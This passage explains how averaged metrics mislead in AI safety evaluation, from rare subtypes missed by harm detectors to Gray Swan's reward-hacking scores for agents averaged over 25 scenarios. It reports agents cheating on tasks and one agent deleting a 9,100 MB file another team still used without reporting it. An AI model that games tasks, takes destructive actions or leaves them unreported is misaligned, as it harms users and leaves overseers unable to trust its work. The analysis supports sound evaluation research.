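| Weighted balanced accuracy | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

So a metric that keeps the common class from dominating the score does not keep a large subtype of the rare class from dominating it. Part of the gap comes from the experiment's design, however. The largest subtype always makes up at least half of the rare class, so its score and the full score have to correlate. The smallest can have very few examples. In one dataset the rare class has 15 examples in eight subtypes, and a score based on one or two examples would correlate weakly with any other score.

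The effect of weighting subtypes equally varied by dataset. On a letter-recognition dataset, AUROC was 0.74 on the full test set but 0.59 when every subtype counted equally, because the forest did worse on the rarer letters. On a wine dataset, the two figures were the same to within 0.001. On a few datasets, the equally weighted score was higher because a rare subtype was easy to separate from the common class. Rare subtypes are therefore not always detected badly, and a developer has to measure how well each one is detected.

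Standard remedies for imbalance seemed to make the problem worse. The gap between the two AUROC correlations grew from about 0.44 to about 0.70 when Bellinger and colleagues oversampled the rare class, undersampled the common one, added synthetic examples or used class weights. They suspect that these methods reinforce the imbalance inside the rare class. For example, duplicating unsafe transcripts at random mostly adds copies of the most common kind of harm.

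Their weighting needs subtype labels, which a developer of a detector usually lacks. An expert in the field can list the kinds of harm they expect and label the test cases accordingly, but this works only for kinds that someone thinks of. The developer can also read the missed cases and look for something they share, such as a language, a tool or an unusual length. This takes little time when there are few misses, but it cannot find a subtype that the test set lacks. If a subtype makes up 1% of unsafe cases, the test set needs 299 unsafe cases for a 95% chance of including at least one example of it.

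A third method is to group similar unsafe cases automatically, for instance using a model's internal activations, and calculate recall for each cluster. Bellinger and colleagues suggest that future work use clusters to set the weights. With few unsafe cases, some clusters will have low recall by chance. Suppose a detector catches 80% of every kind of harm and a developer sorts 100 unsafe cases into 20 clusters of five. There is about a 70% chance that the detector catches two or fewer cases in at least one cluster. Low recall in a cluster is a reason to collect more similar cases and test again before changing the detector.

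### A cheating rate averaged over 25 scenarios

Scores for whole models have the same problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

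If all 25 scenarios have equal weight, Astra's average of 0.8% means that its cheating rates add up to 20 percentage points. It could have cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Gemini 4 Neon's rates add up to 200 points, so it could have cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. A model that cheats occasionally in every scenario can have the same score as one that cheats reliably in a single scenario, although the second model's cheating is easier to fix and easier for someone to exploit.

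Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to free up space in a shared store of build files. An agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The scores make sense only as the tracker defines them, as averages of the shares of runs in which a model cheated. Faisal describes them as shares of scenarios, but 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of a scenario.

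Five runs are very few to judge a single scenario. If a scenario had only one variant, one cheating run would give it a 20% rate, enough by itself to produce Astra's overall score. The exact 95% interval for one run in five is 0.5% to 72%. Averaging over scenarios reduces this noise only a little. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5's score as 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 also scored 4.1%, and the two models could be cheating in entirely different scenarios.

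The average also depends on whether it is taken over scenarios or environments. Suppose all of Astra's cheating happened in one scenario, and that scenario was the only one in its environment. Averaging over the 11 environments instead of the 25 scenarios would raise the score from 0.8% to 1.8%. If the environment had four scenarios, the same change would lower the score to 0.5%.

A company choosing an agent can replace the equal weights with its own:

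expected cheating rate = sum over scenarios of (share of the company's tasks × cheating rate in that scenario).

If Astra did cheat in 20% of runs in one scenario and nowhere else, its expected cheating rate at a company would depend on how many of the company's tasks resembled that scenario. If 60% did, the expected rate would be 12%, which is 15 times the published average. If none did, it would be zero. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes its results by environment, which allows a rougher version of this calculation.

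Gray Swan does not merge its 17 benchmarks into one safety score, and its results suggest that doing so would be unwise. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% for reward hacking, 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulative design tricks). Models also rank differently on different benchmarks. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting prompt injection. A company whose agents read e-mail from strangers might reasonably prefer a model that resists prompt injection well, even if it ranks poorly on cheating.
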